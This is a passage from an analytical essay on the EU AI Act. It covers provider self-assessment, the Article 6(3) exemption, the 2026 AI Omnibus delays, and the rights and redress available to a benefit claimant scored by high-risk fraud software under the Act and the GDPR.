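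Cost is not a strong reason for self-assessment either, on the Commission's own figures. The summary of its impact assessment put the price of an average high-risk system at around €170,000, the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000, and verification at another €3,000 to €7,500. Verification would therefore add at most about 4.4% to the price, though the burden would be greater for a small company selling a cheap system. The Commission also estimated that each country would need between one and 25 full-time staff for the authorities that were supposed to catch what self-assessment missed, and a country at the lower end could not have examined many systems.

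### Article 6(3) and the AI Omnibus

The adopted Act kept internal control for the same seven areas and also lets companies decide beforehand whether their system is high-risk. Under the proposal, a system with a purpose listed in Annex III was automatically high-risk. Under Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, the provider may conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts job applications into a standard format might qualify for this exemption, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

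In a joint paper of June 2026, EDRi and eight other organisations called Article 6(3) "a huge victory for industry lobbyists". The profiling rule limits that victory, since many of the systems EDRi had criticised in 2021 score or classify individuals. Still, the company that wants to avoid the obligations makes the first decision about whether they apply. The main public check is that the company must register the system and its decision in the EU database.

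In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting this registration duty as part of the AI Omnibus. Regulators could still have asked a company for its internal reasoning, but they might not have known which companies to ask. Parliament and the national governments kept the duty in their deal of 7 May 2026. Naranjo and Day (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, called this "the only good news" in the agreement and wrote that registration "was largely saved". The public entry still shows that a company exempted itself, but according to the joint paper it no longer has to give the company's reasons or name the countries where it sells the system.

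Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 with 423 votes in favour. Naranjo objected most strongly to its delays. The obligations for systems in Annex III, originally due to apply in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. He also criticised the removal of AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules, which he described as a direct demand from German industry.

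The AI Act adopted in 2024 already let small companies provide "simplified technical documentation", and the Omnibus extends this option to firms with up to 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. Naranjo presented the option as new for small companies. He warned that it would follow a model the Commission has yet to write, and that the public would learn less as a result. However, technical documentation goes to authorities and assessors, not to the public, so the risk is that inspectors will have less to work with. This is still a serious loss when companies assess themselves, because a company's own file is often the only evidence that it carried out the check.

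Naranjo's criticism of the procedure was stronger. The Omnibus, which postponed the rules, passed in seven months without an impact assessment and, in his view, without meaningful consultation. By contrast, the Commission's internal scrutiny board rejected the first impact assessment for the original proposal after a meeting in December 2020, and approved a substantially revised version only in March 2021.

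The Omnibus's supporters argued that the standards and guidance companies needed were not ready, and that fewer administrative burdens would make European companies more competitive. The first argument is partly convincing, because companies that assess themselves need something definite to measure their products against, and harmonised standards were supposed to provide it. EDRi and its partners replied that the Commission should have supplied guidance and properly funded the authorities instead of changing the law. That might have helped, but guidance, unlike harmonised standards, does not give a company the legal presumption that it has complied. On competitiveness, Naranjo answered that the same laws apply to the technology giants and have not stopped them from consolidating their dominance. That is little evidence of how the laws affect the smaller firms that the simplified rules are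 meant to help.

Missing standards cannot justify every effect of the delay. The adopted Act already exempted systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules began, unless their providers substantially modified them. The Omnibus moved that cut-off to December 2027. EDRi and its partners pointed out that this rewards companies for selling early. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if unmodified. If a company sold a police force a lawful version of the reoffending program in November 2027, officers could use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk requirements applied to it.

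## Missing rights and redress for affected people

EDRi called the proposal "a regulation for companies, not people", because providers owed nearly all of its duties to deployers or authorities. A person scored by a high-risk system could not enforce any of the requirements on its provider, and usually nobody had to tell her that the system existed.

### Who had to inform whom

Under Article 13, the provider had to give the deployer instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, its foreseeable risks to people's rights and its performance on the groups it was meant for. Neither the provider nor the deployer had to share this information with people the system turned down, who could also have used it. EDRi noted in August 2021 that providers could define accuracy for themselves, so even the deployer might not learn much.

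Article 29 required deployers to follow these instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend it if they had reason to think it endangered people's rights. Article 14 required providers to design systems so that a human could overrule them. Both rules could have protected people indirectly, but deployers could organise the human oversight as they liked, and the proposal gave outsiders no right to insist on it. EDRi also feared that Article 29 would let technology companies dictate to governments, since an agency had to obey its supplier's instructions. This fear seems exaggerated, because the article left the agency's other legal duties intact.

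The only duties owed directly to the public were the notices in Article 52 about chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, most of which had exceptions for criminal investigations. A job applicant would get no notice about the high-risk software that ranked her, even though a shopper would get one about a sales chatbot.

Article 60 would create a public database of high-risk systems. Only providers would have to register, so the public could see that a product was on the market but not which police force or welfare office had bought it. For systems used in policing and migration, the database would also omit the instructions for use. EDRi welcomed the database but wanted it to list uses as well as products.

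The European Commission believed the proposal did make redress possible, through transparency, traceability and "strong ex post controls". Providers had 15 days to report malfunctions that breached fundamental rights law. Equality bodies and other rights authorities could demand a system's documentation, and market surveillance authorities, which police products after sale, could have the system withdrawn. A withdrawal would protect everyone the system might affect, which a single lawsuit often doesn't. But these controls did not give people who had already been harmed a decision on their case or compensation.

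### What EDRi and its allies demanded

In August 2021, EDRi wanted deployers to carry out a human rights impact assessment before using a high-risk system. They would have to consult affected groups, publish the results and abandon the system if they could not show how they would reduce the harms. EDRi also wanted deployers to register each use in the public database, with a contact point, and public authorities to tell everyone affected by an AI system's decision how and why it was made, even if the system was not high-risk.

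EDRi, Access Now and eight other groups then drafted *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a joint statement that 114 organisations supported in November. It proposed two individual rights enforceable in court: a right not to be subject to AI that broke the law or posed an unacceptable risk, and a right to a clear explanation of any decision taken with the help of a system the law covered. The signatories also wanted an effective remedy for individuals and groups, and a right for public interest organisations to file complaints that would trigger an investigation.

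Complaints by organisations matter because a claimant sees only her own case, while an advice centre that hears from two hundred claimants may notice that most are single mothers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made similar demands in March 2022, according to Computer Weekly's *EU Act ‘must empower those affected by AI systems to take action’* (2022). The Institute wanted the law to recognise "affected persons" as well as providers and users, and the adopted Act uses that term.

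These demands would have had drawbacks. A duty to investigate every complaint about any AI system could overwhelm a small authority, and a detailed account of how a fraud score works could help people evade it. The Commission was also concerned about trade secrets. These are reasons to limit what an explanation contains, but they don't justify not telling someone that software has scored her.

### A benefit claimant under the proposal and the GDPR

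A welfare office might use software to score claimants for fraud risk, as the Dutch government did with its SyRI system, and stop a woman's payments after the software flags her. EDRi doubted that the proposal's ban on social scoring would cover such software, because the ban was aimed at general-purpose scores. The software would still be high-risk, since Annex III covered decisions about public benefits.

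Under the proposal, she could search the database and might find the product, but the entry would not show whether her own office used it. The office would not have to tell her if she asked. EDRi wrote that she would also have no mechanism for alerting the authorities. This is not quite right, because Article 63 applied the EU's general market surveillance law to AI, and that law already required authorities to have procedures for following up complaints. But the proposal gave her no right to an investigation, and the authority could not restore her payments.

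The GDPR offered her more protection. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as stopping a benefit does. But national law can authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards, and the office could argue that the suspension was not solely automated because an official had approved it. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA*, a case on credit scores, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

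She could also ask the office for information about the logic behind an automated decision. In 2021 EDRi thought Article 22 would often fail to secure a right to an explanation, and scholars were divided. The court largely settled this in 2025, when it ruled that people can obtain an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. So the GDPR now gives her a stronger right to an explanation than EDRi expected, at least when the decision counts as automated.

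The GDPR's complaint procedures were much stronger than the proposal's:

- Article 77 lets her complain to the data protection authority.
- Article 78 lets her take the authority to court, including when it leaves her without news of her complaint for three months.
- Article 79 lets her sue the welfare office directly.
- Article 80 lets a non-profit organisation do these things for her, and member states may allow it to act without her instructions.

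In April 2021, EDRi asked for collective redress "similar to" the GDPR's. The GDPR's provisions cover only breaches of data protection law. Poorly tested fraud software does not necessarily break that law, even if it flags the wrong people.

### Did existing law already provide a remedy?

The adopted Act states that EU law already provides effective remedies for people harmed by AI. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), of the digital rights organisation Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, reject this claim in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*. They base their view on the organisation's research into the relevant laws.

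The claimant does have remedies outside AI law. She can appeal against the suspension under national administrative law, which is probably the quickest way to get her money back. But the appeal would decide only whether she was entitled to the benefit, so the software could go on flagging others. Existing law can also stop a whole system. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Campaign groups brought that case, which few claimants could have done alone.

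Equality law would help her only if she could connect the flag to a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. EDRi complained that this law puts a high burden of proof on individuals. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point out that the burden shifts to the defendant once the claimant has established a preliminary case of discrimination. She would have difficulty getting that far, because she might need to show that the software flags foreign-born claimants twice as often as others, and the office holds those figures. If the software had flagged her simply for being poor, she might have no discrimination claim at all.

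Liability law was supposed to fill part of the gap. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let people obtain evidence about a high-risk system before deciding whether to sue. That evidence could have helped them judge whether they had a case, though they would still have had to prove it under national liability rules to get compensation. According to Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, the existence of this proposal was used to justify the AI Act's limited approach to redress. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after the Act had passed.

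Lazaro Cabrera and Maier consider the revised Product Liability Directive an incomplete substitute. It lets a court order a defendant to disclose evidence, but only once a claimant has sued and made a plausible case. The directive would hardly help this claimant, because it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, and she has lost income.

The claim that existing law was enough is therefore strongest for her individual payments and weaker for finding out whether the software was at fault.

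### What the adopted Act gives her

The adopted Act helps affected people most by giving them more information. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system in decisions about them. Public bodies must also register this use in the EU database. AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis to which EDRi contributed, credits campaigners with winning transparency duties for deployers. But private deployers do not have to register, so a job applicant could not look up an employer's software. Police and migration authorities register only in a non-public section.

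Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders that score creditworthiness, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The welfare office would have to identify who might be affected and the specific risks to them, set out what it would do if those risks materialised, and publish a summary. AlgorithmWatch objects that the office does not have to decide whether the risks are acceptable, prevent them where possible or consult claimants. Article 27 also lacks a requirement EDRi had wanted, that the office abandon a system whose harms it cannot reduce.

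The AI Omnibus changed Article 27(4) to require cross-references between this assessment and the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Naranjo warned in June 2026 that this could blur the two and let companies treat narrower checks as sufficient. The 2024 text already allowed the rights assessment to build on the data protection one, so the change is smaller than his warning suggests. His concern is still reasonable, because a benefits office might examine carefully whether it handles claimants' records lawfully but give little thought to how a family would live if it stopped their payments by mistake.

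Article 86 gives an affected person the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that the right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure and that EU or national law can restrict it further. A government might use such a restriction to keep fraud investigations secret.

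Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore questions how much the new right adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but concludes that it can still be useful. It adds most for decisions in which a human plays a real part. If an official considered the score along with other evidence before stopping the payments, Article 22 of the GDPR might not apply but Article 86 would.

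*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, "the software indicated an elevated risk" would be useless to the claimant. She would need to know, for example, that a change of address had raised her score, so that she could show the address was wrong.

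Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, whether or not the system affected them, although AlgorithmWatch criticised the remedies chapter for not letting public interest organisations complain. The bigger problem is that the authority does not have to investigate or even reply, and the Act provides no judicial oversight of how it handles complaints, as Lazaro Cabrera and Maier note. Article 85 thus adds little to the general market surveillance procedures that already applied under the proposal, and is much weaker than Articles 77 and 78 of the GDPR.

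The Act's collective actions don't help her much either. Organisations can sue over breaches of the Act under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, but that law protects consumers against traders, and a welfare office paying benefits is not normally a trader.

An affected person may also have to wait to use Article 86. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the European Commission's *Article 86* still includes it in the text as amended that July. But the AI Omnibus delays Articles 26 and 27 along with the Annex III rules. Until December 2027, an office could argue that its software does not yet legally count as high-risk.

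In March 2026, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier called redress a "core weakness" of the Act and found that none of the Omnibus proposals then under discussion would strengthen redress. They want stronger collective actions and a reversed burden of proof in cases involving AI. With the burden reversed, a welfare office, for example, would have to use records that the claimant has never seen to show that its software had treated her lawfully.
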